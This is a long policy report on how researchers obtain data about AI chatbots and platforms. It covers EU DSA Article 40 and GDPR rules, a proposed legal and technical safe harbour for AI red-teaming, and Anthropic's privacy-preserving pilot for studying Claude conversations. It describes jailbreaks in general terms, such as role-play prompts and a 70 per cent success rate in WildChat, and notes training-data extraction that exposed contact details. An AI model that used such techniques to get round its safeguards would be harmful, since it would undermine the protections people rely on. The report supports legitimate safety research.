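Most of the personal data in an application, such as names and employment contracts, concern the researchers. Each coordinator is a separate controller of the data it uses to manage applications. The European Commission is a processor because it runs the portal on the coordinators' behalf.

OpenAI is the controller of its users' data, including when it prepares the data for researchers. It does not need the users' consent, because both a reasoned request and Article 40(12) put it under a legal obligation to provide the data. According to the Regulation's preamble, the exception for substantial public interest covers special category data.

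Once the researchers receive the data, either they or their university becomes a controller too. The Regulation does not state this outright, but it requires them to have their own legal basis, either a task in the public interest or legitimate interests. EU competition rules require Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines and chatbots, as Southern (2026) explains in *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*. The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus (2026), welcomed the plan to divide responsibility similarly there, with Google and the recipients as separate controllers. Responsibility would be less clear if the researchers worked in a secure environment run by OpenAI, because they would decide what to analyse while OpenAI controlled the machines.

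Special category data, such as political opinions, are a bigger problem for the researchers than for OpenAI. The two exceptions open to researchers, for substantial public interest and for research, both depend on EU or national law. The Regulation's preamble treats the Regulation itself as sufficient for the public-interest exception, but that passage is about the company's duties. It may not cover a researcher's own analysis, so she should also cite a national research law if her country has one.

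She has to submit several data protection documents:

- an explanation of her legal basis, including the exception she relies on for any special category data
- an assessment of the risks to the people in the data
- a description of her security measures, her proposed method of access, and her plans for storing and deleting the data

High-risk projects also need a full data protection impact assessment, and Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* recommends one in doubtful cases too. A study of thousands of people's political conversations would almost certainly need one. If the researcher asks only for aggregate statistics, she can skip the GDPR risk assessment, according to the Center for User Rights, part of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which supported DRI's case against X. But she must show the coordinator that the figures are anonymous.

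### Can privacy justify a refusal?

The coordinator can reject an application on privacy grounds if the researcher asks for more data than she needs or cannot protect the data. It can also consult the data protection authority.

Facebook could suspend the NYU researchers based on its own view of users' privacy, but under Article 40(4) OpenAI would have to persuade a regulator or a court. Harm to users' privacy is not one of the listed grounds for seeking changes to a request. OpenAI might argue that users' conversations are "confidential information", since the DSA mentions trade secrets only as the main example. That argument is plausible for conversations about illness or a divorce, but OpenAI would still have to show that the chosen method of access left a significant vulnerability, and the coordinator would decide whether it had.

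The EDPB has not yet explained how the GDPR applies to this procedure. The table of contents of its final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September 2026, lists no section on researcher access. The EDPB's consultation draft (2025) expressly excluded data sharing with researchers under the DSA. Some respondents noted the gap, and the EDPB (2026) replied in its report on the consultation that it would address the subject separately.

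The draft did state that the DSA does not override the GDPR, so authorities must apply the two laws together. A researcher who mishandles the data can therefore still face action from a data protection authority, even if a coordinator approved her access.

### AlgorithmWatch's request to Google

AlgorithmWatch, which ended its Instagram project in 2021 under pressure from Facebook, made one of the first applications in October 2025. It wanted to study AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. According to its press release, it asked how many people still visited websites after a search and how many stayed on Google and read the summary. If readers stop clicking through to news sites, those sites lose income, and the DSA lists harm to media pluralism as a systemic risk.

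The summaries could also be wrong. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* reported that several still named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor in September 2025, months after he had left office. Google had submitted a risk assessment before launching the feature in Europe, according to MLex's *Google's AI summaries are under DSA scrutiny, EU regulator says*, but AlgorithmWatch complained that the assessment's details remained unknown.

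The group sent its application to the German coordinator, although Ireland, where Google has its EU base, makes the final decision. This was its second attempt. On 17 February 2024, 20 months before the detailed rules took effect, it had asked for data about chatbots and the European Parliament elections.

Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using its vetted-researcher access, but they probably meant that it had applied for access. AlgorithmWatch's own statements describe only a request. On 16 September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference in Hamburg that no application under Article 40(4) had yet succeeded, as Bruns (2026) reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Privacy can hardly explain the delay in AlgorithmWatch's case, because Google could answer its question with totals that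 reveal nobody's searches.

Two other researchers, Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, have meanwhile studied the same question. They found that AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by 40 per cent without making users think the search results were better, according to *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026). Google's own figures could show whether the effect is similar across the EU. Radsch notes that the study came too late for a US case. In September 2025 the judge refused to give publishers a way to keep their content out of Google's AI products, partly because no publisher had testified about the existing options.

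### Other applications

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most applications concerned social media, and AI features were among the main topics. In 2026, the law firm Matheson noted in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that the Irish regulator had not yet sent any company a reasoned request. Ireland is responsible for much of the work because most designated services have their EU base there.

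In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) give a detailed account of their team's rejected application for TikTok data about the 2024 Romanian presidential election. The team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar wanted to study whether paid influencers and political live streams had unfairly promoted some candidates. They applied on 28 October 2025, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026.

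The applicants had failed five of the seven conditions. The regulator found too little evidence of their independence and data security, and too little justification for the data and periods they had requested. It also wanted a better explanation of how they would publish their results without exposing personal data. They could not prove that they worked for a research organisation because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had applied through the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but learned that Irish law governed the decision.

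Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They prepared the application like a bid for research funding, but they needed help from their universities' lawyers, security staff and data protection officers. They also accept that such sensitive data need strict checks. But the Irish regulator did not publish its guidance until February 2026, more than three months after they applied. Two of the applicants had even taken part in a pilot of the procedure. A small campaign group with no legal department would probably find the procedure even harder.

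Some of these problems should ease as coordinators publish guidance and universities gain experience. The companies' poor data catalogues may be a problem for longer. Weller called them underdeveloped and highly superficial, and said that researchers understand the internal data of search engines less well than that of social networks. Anyone who applies for ChatGPT data will have to guess part of what OpenAI stores.

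### A request about news sources during an election

Suppose a university team wants to know how ChatGPT selects news sources during a national election. It could break the question into parts, some of which do not require anyone's conversations:

| What the team wants to learn | What it needs | Must it see users' conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| Which outlets ChatGPT cites in reply to standard questions | Its own prompts and ChatGPT's replies | No |
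| How ChatGPT chooses and ranks sources | Ranking rules, lists of blocked or preferred outlets, records of changes, test results | No |
| Which outlets voters saw, and how often they clicked | Daily totals for each outlet and country | No, but OpenAI must analyse them |
| Whether answers described the cited articles correctly | A sample of real answers with their links | Yes, at least ChatGPT's side |
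| Whether voters with different politics got different outlets | Conversations, and what ChatGPT had stored about the users | Yes |

The team can begin with its own prompts, without using Article 40(4), though it would have to check OpenAI's terms of service. It could ask the same 200 questions every day and record the links. It could also set up test accounts with invented political views to see whether ChatGPT gives them different sources. Tests with invented prompts would not show how often real voters get different sources because of their views, and the team could use that limitation to justify its application for internal data.

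OpenAI would probably object to releasing its ranking rules, because they are trade secrets and publishers could use them to manipulate the results. The coordinator could deal with this by letting the team read the rules in a secure environment and publish only its conclusions.

The totals would show which outlets reached voters. They should leave out very small groups, so that nobody could work out what one person in a small town asked. If thousands of users ask what *Le Monde* thinks of a candidate, links to *Le Monde* will rise even if ChatGPT does not favour it. OpenAI should count questions that name an outlet separately. It would also have to decide which conversations were about the election, so the team should supply the definition and ask for error rates. The reporters who studied Amsterdam's welfare model similarly had to trust the city's totals.

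OpenAI might reply that no such totals exist. Under the Regulation, a request may be changed because the data do not exist, but the Regulation does not settle whether a company must calculate new figures from records it already holds. The team could instead ask for one row per answer, with the date, country, links and whether ChatGPT had searched the web. The rows would contain no conversation text or account numbers. They would show how often ChatGPT answered election questions without searching, but OpenAI might dispute whether the designation covers those answers.

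The team needs the text of ChatGPT's answers to judge whether it described an article fairly, because totals and links don't show this. Those answers often repeat personal details from the users' questions. To find out whether real users' politics affected the sources they were given, the team also needs what people wrote, what ChatGPT had stored about them, and some way to infer their political views. These are special category data about people who never agreed to take part.

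Removing users' names would not protect everyone. Talus pointed out in the EDPB's letter about Google that even if the person searching is anonymised, the GDPR still fully applies to other people in the data. A ChatGPT conversation may similarly name a colleague or include a message from a friend. The coordinator could reasonably limit the team to a small sample in a secure environment, let it run its own classifier there, and allow only totals to leave.

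The team should therefore apply separately for the data with conversations and the data without them. Coimisiún na Meán allows several applications at once, though each must meet all the conditions. If the regulator found the request for conversations disproportionate, it could still approve the other application.

Even a perfect application could come too late to help voters. The first round of the French presidential election is due in April 2027. If the team applied on 4 January, the Irish regulator's 80 working days would run until about the end of April. The team could study the campaign afterwards only if OpenAI had kept the records, and the Regulation does not require a company to preserve data while an application is pending.

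## Terms of service for AI models and the proposed safe harbour

A research team can test ChatGPT with its own prompts without a regulator's approval, but it must accept OpenAI's terms of service. AI developers' terms include a usage policy that prohibits customers from doing things such as producing hate speech or getting round the model's safety measures. Developers wrote these rules to stop misuse, but the rules also apply to researchers testing how easily someone could misuse the model.

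If a developer closes a researcher's account, she also loses access to that model for all her other work. Social networks have less of this power, because outsiders can often read their public pages without logging in. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that prominent AI models required an account, and that nobody without one could see their output.

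Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and 22 co-authors proposed that developers offer independent researchers a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith testing under set conditions. Their paper covers bias, privacy leaks, copyright, dangerous instructions and "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

### Suspended accounts and cautious researchers

The paper reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed much about how they enforced their rules. Only Google and Inflection gave users some explanation for blocking a prompt, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. A researcher could therefore lose her account without learning which prompt had caused it or whom to ask.

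"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. It withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot tell how many suspensions there were or what the researchers had done. The one case it describes involved Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper. He and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had shown that Midjourney's image generator had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for the tests without warning or explanation. The suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars in lost subscription fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

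Midjourney also changed its terms. In the new terms, it warned that if a user knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Anyone testing whether the generator copies film stills has to prompt it to produce copies, and could reasonably worry about that clause.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* bases its evidence that researchers censor themselves on informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues. It reports that many researchers wait to see what happens to whoever goes first, and that some may choose milder tests or show their results only to close contacts. In a talk with the same title, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Longpre added that some also fear for their chances of a job at AI companies.

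The authors acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who never started such research, so it may understate the effect. But the people they spoke to had an interest in changing the rules, and the paper says OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. The paper establishes that companies do suspend researchers, but not how often.

Researchers can avoid suspension by testing a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) they can download and run themselves. This is one reason so much of the research used Meta's Llama models. But a test of Llama reveals little about the filters and hidden instructions that surround ChatGPT, which has far more users. Downloaded models also still carry some contractual risk. The licence for Llama 2, for example, ended a user's rights if the model's output was used in intellectual property litigation.

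### What security researchers already have

The proposal is based on a practice in computer security. Someone who discovers a way into a company's customer database is expected to report it privately and give the company time, usually 90 days, to fix it before publishing. In return, many companies promise not to sue people who follow these rules, and some pay them a "bug bounty". Since 2022, the US Justice Department has also had a policy of not charging people under computer crime law for good-faith security research.

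These protections mostly covered only traditional security flaws. In early 2024 Anthropic and Meta protected people who reported problems such as unauthorised access to accounts, but not those who got a chatbot to produce hate speech. Both companies also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so they could change their minds about a researcher after she had embarrassed them.

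The security model needs some adjustment for AI. A software bug is usually a specific mistake that the company can patch. A chatbot that ranks women below equally qualified men has no single faulty line of code, and the company may still be working on the problem after 90 days. Secrecy is also less useful in that case, because there is no attacker to hide the flaw from and the women it disadvantages would benefit from knowing about it.

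### A legal promise and a technical one

Longpre and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour in which developers would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows their disclosure rules. Developers would treat this research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and waive any terms of service that forbid it. They would not have the final say on whether a researcher acted in good faith, so she could defend her conduct in court.

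As evidence of the legal risk, the paper cites OpenAI's response to a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times*, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. But OpenAI made that allegation as a defendant, and the paper does not describe any AI developer suing a safety researcher. For most testers, losing an account was the more immediate threat.

The technical safe harbour addresses that threat. A developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would reinstate those it had wrongly suspended. The proposal includes two ways to do this. Universities and non-profits could decide who counts as a researcher, hand out access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Or the developer could keep making the decisions but let researchers appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer.

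The appendix combines elements of both. A researcher registers her name, institution, topic and timetable before she starts. If the developer's monitoring software later flags her account, staff check whether the prompts match her plan and whether she has followed the disclosure rules. They can still suspend her account, but they must give a reason. She can appeal under published criteria and a fixed timetable of, for example, 30 days.

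Neither promise protects a researcher from criminal law. Some countries ban generating certain images, whatever the purpose, and the authors recommend that governments create separate protections for tests that involve generating them.

### Impostors and the cost of vetting

Developers mainly worry that attackers will pose as researchers. The paper responds that protection would depend on what people do. Someone who uses a model to commit fraud has broken the rules and can't claim the safe harbour, even if they call themselves a researcher.

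The proposed safe harbour works well for lawsuits, because a court judges conduct after the event, but less well for account suspensions. If someone is asking a model how to make a nerve agent, the developer has to decide immediately whether to suspend the account, and an appeal a month later cannot undo the harm of a wrong decision. Registering researchers would help the developer decide, but criminals could steal a registered researcher's key. A developer could reasonably suspend accounts first and offer a quick appeal in the most dangerous subjects, without suspending accounts for tests of bias or political slant.

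Vetting also costs money. Developers' existing access programmes had few staff, and some applicants never heard back. Universities could take over much of the work, but a university responsible for every misused key may refuse to approve risky projects. The appendix also makes membership of a recognised research institution a condition for keeping an account. Southen, an artist whose case the paper uses to show why protection is needed, might have failed that condition. The legal safe harbour avoids this problem because it does not depend on who the researcher is.

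The authors concede that their proposal needs a fuller response to counterarguments, and that its effect on misuse needs empirical study.

### What companies have promised since

After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its legal protection in January 2024 to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors found the scope ambiguous. According to the authors' summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Cohere allowed users to attack its model if they reported the results, but made no explicit promise not to sue.

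More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. Many leading developers had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Yet Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025), written by six of the proposal's authors, reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. This conclusion was based on the 2024 review of seven companies rather than a new survey.

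OpenAI and Anthropic still kept fairly tight control over outside testing in January 2026, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI chose the members of its network of outside red teamers and commissioned their work, so the testing was not independent auditing. Some members worked as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers could apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse.

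Anthropic's disclosure policy covered testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and allowed only what was "minimally required" to prove that one existed. These limits suit a search for a broken login, but a study of bias may need thousands of answers, because one unfair answer proves very little. Anthropic said it supported researchers' right to publish and only wanted to coordinate the timing.

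The broadest industry statement came from HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes for other firms. Companies that adopt its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, and grant researchers limited exemptions from their terms. They also promise to support a researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised research. The protection covers unintended output and attempts to get round safety measures, according to *Safe Harbor*, HackerOne's guide for its customers. The guide cites *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a later paper on how outsiders should report AI flaws, which Longpre and some of his co-authors also worked on.

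HackerOne's version fixes one of the main faults of the 2024 policies. A company may not decide alone that a researcher acted in bad faith or withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they are to refer to best practice, but the guide does not provide for an independent person to settle the dispute. It also does not commit companies to restoring suspended accounts. HackerOne has thus adopted most of the 2024 proposal's legal half but little of its technical half.

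Companies also have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older safe harbour for security research is on by default in new programmes. Each company still decides which of its systems researchers may test. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but does not name any company that has adopted the AI safe harbour.

### The copyright exemption that researchers did not get

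Some researchers asked the government for protection instead, through an exemption from Section 1201, the US ban on bypassing access controls. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption covering research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, wanted it to cover other harmful output too. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner stressed the value of such research. Opponents included the organizations behind copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared that the exemption would extend to any disc player with AI in it.

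In *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended refusing the exemption. She called the research socially important and thought it probably did not infringe copyright. But after considering three kinds of barrier on hosted services such as ChatGPT, she concluded that Section 1201 did not obstruct the research.

The first was the login. A password does control access, but a researcher who opens a new account after a ban is still entering a valid password, and most district courts that have ruled on this do not treat it as bypassing. The second was the limit on how many prompts a user can send in a given time. A researcher who slows down complies with the limit. The Register had little evidence about switching internet addresses, but she did not think it counted as bypassing either. That view could also help scrapers who switch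 addresses to get past a block, though courts do not have to follow it.

The last barrier was the model's safeguards, such as filters and safety training. Researchers get past them with "jailbreak" prompts, for example by hiding a forbidden question inside a role-play. The Register saw no evidence that these prompts disable anything or that the system processes them differently from other prompts.

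She decided that the real obstacles were the companies' terms of service and their enforcement, which she had no power to change. In support, she quoted Longpre and colleagues' warning that legal safe harbours do not prevent account suspensions. They had used that point to argue for a technical safe harbour, but she used it to argue against a legal exemption.

The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted all the Register's recommendations in October 2024, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Hacking Policy Council was nevertheless pleased, because it had wanted confirmation that common testing methods do not violate Section 1201. This reading is fair within limits, but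 a researcher who broke into someone else's account could not rely on the Register's reasoning.

The U.S. Copyright Office has sorted the proposals for the next round of Section 1201 exemptions into ten classes, and supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). To succeed where Weiss failed, researchers would need to show that Section 1201 prevents a specific AI test. Even if the Office granted an exemption, a developer could close the researchers' accounts.

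### Tests that bring out personal data

So far the obstacles have come from contracts, because most tests of a chatbot involve no personal data except the researcher's own. Research on memorisation can expose other people's personal data, because language models sometimes store passages from their training data and repeat them word for word. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and others got ChatGPT to reproduce parts of its training data, including real people's contact details.

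The people whose phone numbers the chatbot gave out had no practical way to discover this themselves. But to show that a chatbot can give out real phone numbers rather than invented ones, researchers have to collect some and check them, which adds slightly to the privacy problem they are exposing.

If the GDPR applies and the researcher relies on legitimate interests, she has a good argument that the processing is necessary, since measuring how much a model leaks requires making it leak. She should still keep as little data as possible. Her software could count the phone numbers and immediately delete most of them, leaving a small sample in secure storage for checking. She could publish the rate of leaks without anyone's details.

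The safe harbour proposed in 2024 does not suit memorisation research well. Under its rules, researchers must not intentionally access other people's data, and if a flaw exposes such data, they must stop testing, report the flaw and delete all copies. These rules are sensible for someone who finds the data by accident, but a memorisation study looks for it on purpose. If the study stopped at the first phone number, it could not tell whether the model leaks such data in one reply in a hundred or one in a million. A safe harbour could instead let researchers collect an agreed number of replies if they store them securely and delete them by a set date. Developers can also invite such work. Meta's bug bounty for Llama 2 appeared to cover the extraction of training data, though Meta still decided what counted as good faith.

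Even a better-drafted promise would bind only the company that made it. Suppose OpenAI agrees not to sue a researcher whose files contain a nurse's home phone number. Under the GDPR, the nurse can still ask the researcher for a copy of her data, object to its use or complain to a regulator, and she can claim compensation if a violation has harmed her. OpenAI cannot waive these rights on her behalf. Twitter's privacy policy, which mentioned reuse for research, did not protect EU DisinfoLab either.

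HackerOne's promise of support against other people's claims would give the researcher a good answer to an accusation of hacking, because the company could confirm that it had authorised the test. That confirmation would not show that she had a legal basis for keeping the nurse's number or that she had stored it safely.

Authorisation may be more useful to the company. According to HackerOne's guide, some privacy laws are unclear about what counts as a reportable data breach, and a statement authorising research may help to distinguish a test from a breach. That would give a developer one less reason to treat a researcher as an intruder. But a model that gave the nurse's number to a researcher may also have given it to other users, and the developer would still have to deal with that.

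## Outside access to chatbot conversations

To learn how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to real patients, researchers need conversation logs, the stored text of users' exchanges with it. Chatbot companies hold nearly all of these logs. Outsiders have studied some logs by asking users for them, by using a company's own software and, in one lawsuit, by getting a court order.

### Why researchers want logs and users may object

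Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, argued that lawmakers were regulating chatbots without knowing how people used them. The report, for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, gives elections as an example. After researchers found that leading chatbots gave voters wrong information, such as the wrong polling place, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections. Without usage data, nobody outside Google could tell whether the restriction did voters more good than harm.

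Logs can also reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. When TikTok contributed to children eating laundry detergent capsules, researchers and journalists could see it and raise the alarm. A chatbot could encourage one person to do something equally dangerous without anyone else noticing. Dependence on a chatbot is even harder to see from outside, because a single request for comfort is unremarkable and may only become a concern when the same person has made a hundred in a month.

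However, the text does not always show what a user is doing. Someone who asks for an email demanding an overdue payment may be a freelancer with a late client or a fraudster, and the conversation could look the same either way.

People write social media posts for an audience, even if a small one, but they usually write to a chatbot in private, sometimes about things they have told nobody else. Nicholas lists medical advice, therapy and sexual pleasure among the uses, and notes that employees paste in source code and confidential business data. If users feared that researchers would read their questions, some would stop asking about illness or debt even when the answers could help them.

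Companies also have commercial reasons to keep logs secret. Outsiders can use logs to show that a product works badly, and competitors can train their own models on them. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley spent $300 training a chatbot on 70,000 conversations that users had shared online, and estimated that its answers were about 90 per cent as good as ChatGPT's.

CDT proposed three ways to give researchers access. Companies can publish reports on how people use their products, which expose hardly any personal data but let the company decide what to count. Users can donate their own conversations, though donors may differ from other users. Companies can also give researchers direct access to the logs, which avoids both problems but carries the greatest privacy risk. To reduce that risk, Nicholas suggested secure computing environments, adding random noise to the data, or having the company run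 researchers' queries for them. In August 2024, no AI company was publicly known to have tried any of these.

### Anthropic's pilot

Anthropic tried the last of these options in 2026. It already had a tool for studying how people used its chatbot, Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, and reports its use on a million conversations. In the pilot, Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups choose the questions: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

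Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied the ordinary chatbot, and METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic left out customers on business plans and developers who build Claude into their own products.

The researchers wrote a fixed set of questions, such as whether Claude pushed back on the user at any point. Claude then read every conversation and answered the questions about each one. If a question had set answers, the software counted how often Claude gave each answer. If it was open-ended, the software grouped similar answers, and Claude wrote a short description of each group. The software dropped any group with too few conversations or users. The researchers received only the descriptions and the totals.

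Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes several rounds of checks. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and could revise them. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. After each run, staff read every cluster description before passing it on, and redacted or removed some:

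| Group | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The affected clusters in Stanford's data were more than twice the average size, so the changes affected a larger share of conversations than of clusters. Oxford's figures also leave out one question, whose results Anthropic withheld because it suspected that bad wording had caused Claude to give wrong answers. Anthropic shared most of the clusters about misuse, but not those that described how users got around its safeguards.

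The agreements gave Anthropic the right to review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise, the researchers could publish what they liked, even if it embarrassed the company. Anthropic read their drafts and asked for some corrections to how they described its tool.

Stanford found that people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. Oxford's early results linked warmth from Claude with more positive users, and refusals with users who pushed back. METR's early results suggested that newer models saved programmers more time. Only Stanford had finished its write-up when Anthropic announced the results in August.

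### Small groups and the privacy test

Dropping small clusters protects people whom a description might single out, but readers can sometimes work out the dropped figures. In Anthropic's example, a table covers 100 conversations and reports that 70 per cent showed low frustration and 29 per cent medium, so the user in the remaining conversation must have been highly frustrated. Anthropic treats this as a harm only if it helps to expose an identifiable person, a small group or an organisation. How large a group must be to be safe also depends on the subject. Narrowing a cluster down to 20 real people matters little if they like swimming, but much more if they want advice on leaving a partner.

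Anthropic judged the data against three criteria from the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation: nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, match it to information held elsewhere, or draw a specific conclusion about that person. Anthropic then gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London the clusters, $1,000 in Claude credits, and two weeks to try to identify users.

They could not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not consider this a privacy violation, since many unrelated people used the project, but it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

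The test is good evidence that outsiders cannot easily trace the published totals to individuals. But it was a single attempt by one team, and it did not cover the security of the logs on Anthropic's servers.

Higher minimums also make rare harms harder to study. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user's delusions in one conversation in 10,000. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 such conversations, and the software might exclude them because there are too few. At the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a month would have 10,000 cases every month.

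If the totals are truly anonymous, the GDPR does not restrict what researchers do with them. The GDPR still applies to Anthropic when it uses Claude to read the conversations of people in the EU. For METR's study, Anthropic sampled only users who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. Anthropic mentions no such condition for the other two studies.

### Errors that nobody could check

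The pilot's main weakness was that nobody could read the conversations to check whether Claude had classified them correctly. Anthropic's own researchers normally reword their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups could practise only on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than the Claude conversations, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the Claude data.

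If a question requires Claude to find something in every conversation, Claude will report it even where it is absent. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude has to state each user's attitude to running, and concludes that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes it. If asked what Claude did wrong, it will similarly report faults in conversations that went well. Claude also tends to describe problems harshly, and can call agreeing with a user "uncritical sycophancy". This is partly because its instructions slightly favour cluster names that clearly describe harmful behaviour.

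In the tool's original tests, about 3 per cent of conversations did not clearly match their cluster's description. Those tests covered only conversation topics, and Anthropic warns against citing them for questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, the subjects of Oxford's study.

The company therefore advises against using open-ended clusters to measure how often a harm occurs. That is a serious limitation, because this was one of the main things CDT hoped to learn from usage data. Questions with set answers are better for counting, particularly if they include an option such as "nothing notable", but they still depend on Claude's judgement. METR partly addressed this by comparing Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with known times from an earlier study of developers, and found that the two were correlated.

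### How independent was the research?

The three groups chose their own questions and reached their own conclusions, but they depended on Anthropic for all their evidence. Anthropic picked them partly because it already knew and trusted them, and it paid for the runs. It drew the samples, operated the software and decided which results to release. It also used its model to assess that model's own behaviour.

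Nothing suggests that Anthropic used this control to hide bad results. It told the researchers why it had changed or removed clusters, and it published the outputs they had received so that others could analyse them. But this account of the pilot comes from Anthropic, and a less scrupulous company could use the same arrangement to withhold unfavourable findings from researchers. Researchers who hope to be invited back also have a reason to avoid offending the company, whatever their contract allows.

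The reporters who studied Amsterdam's welfare model also depended on totals from the city, but they at least had the model's code.

A few changes would make the arrangement more independent. Someone other than Anthropic could choose the researchers, as a regulator does under Article 40(4) of the DSA. An outside reviewer, bound to secrecy, could read a random sample of conversations and report how often Claude had mislabelled them. That would show private text to a stranger, which Anthropic designed the tool to avoid. Less intrusively, researchers could run the tool on conversations donated by Claude users and compare the labels with the text.

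Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run and has not decided how far to expand it. It has invited other researchers to register their interest.

### Donated conversations and public collections

Researchers do not need a company's cooperation if users can download their own conversations and share them. In *AI-Wrapped*, Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026) offered volunteers a report on their habits, styled like a music app's annual summary, in exchange for their conversations. They collected 48,495 conversations from 82 American adults, an average of about 590 each. People used chatbots for creative and professional work and for emotional and existential questions. Some patterns were consistent with over-reliance.

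With hundreds of conversations per person, researchers can see how someone's use changes over a year. But they cannot tell from 82 volunteers how common over-reliance is, and people ashamed of needing a chatbot are unlikely to volunteer. Fang and colleagues found that people could be reluctant to share their conversations even with identifying details removed and a promise of zero data retention. They worried about being judged as well as privacy.

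Other donation projects have also had narrow samples. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) studied how people bring subjective personal questions to chatbots, using ChatGPT and Claude histories only from people who regularly asked such questions and had more than 50 past conversations. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) had eight participants, all of whom had to use Chrome and Gmail. For two weeks, a browser extension prompted them to reflect just after a chatbot conversation and again after a related email, which can reveal what happened after the conversation, as chat logs cannot.

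People who donate their conversations cannot consent for the other people mentioned in them, a problem that also arose with the Instagram feeds in AlgorithmWatch's project. Removing a friend's name may not be enough to hide her identity if the conversation still includes the story of her divorce.

WildChat is a public collection of donated chatbot conversations. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations collected. It contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which used a sample of 100,000 to study how such conversations go wrong. Because the text is public, other researchers can check how it was labelled. Researchers have also used WildChat to study misuse. Nicholas notes that when its users tried jailbreak prompts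 that were already circulating publicly, about 70 per cent of the attempts worked.

The people whose conversations are in WildChat had found a free tool on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *WildVis* (2024), a paper on software for exploring the collection, found a distinct group of conversations about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. People content with their own ChatGPT accounts had little reason to take part. Many others would probably not discuss an illness on a page that told them researchers were collecting the text.

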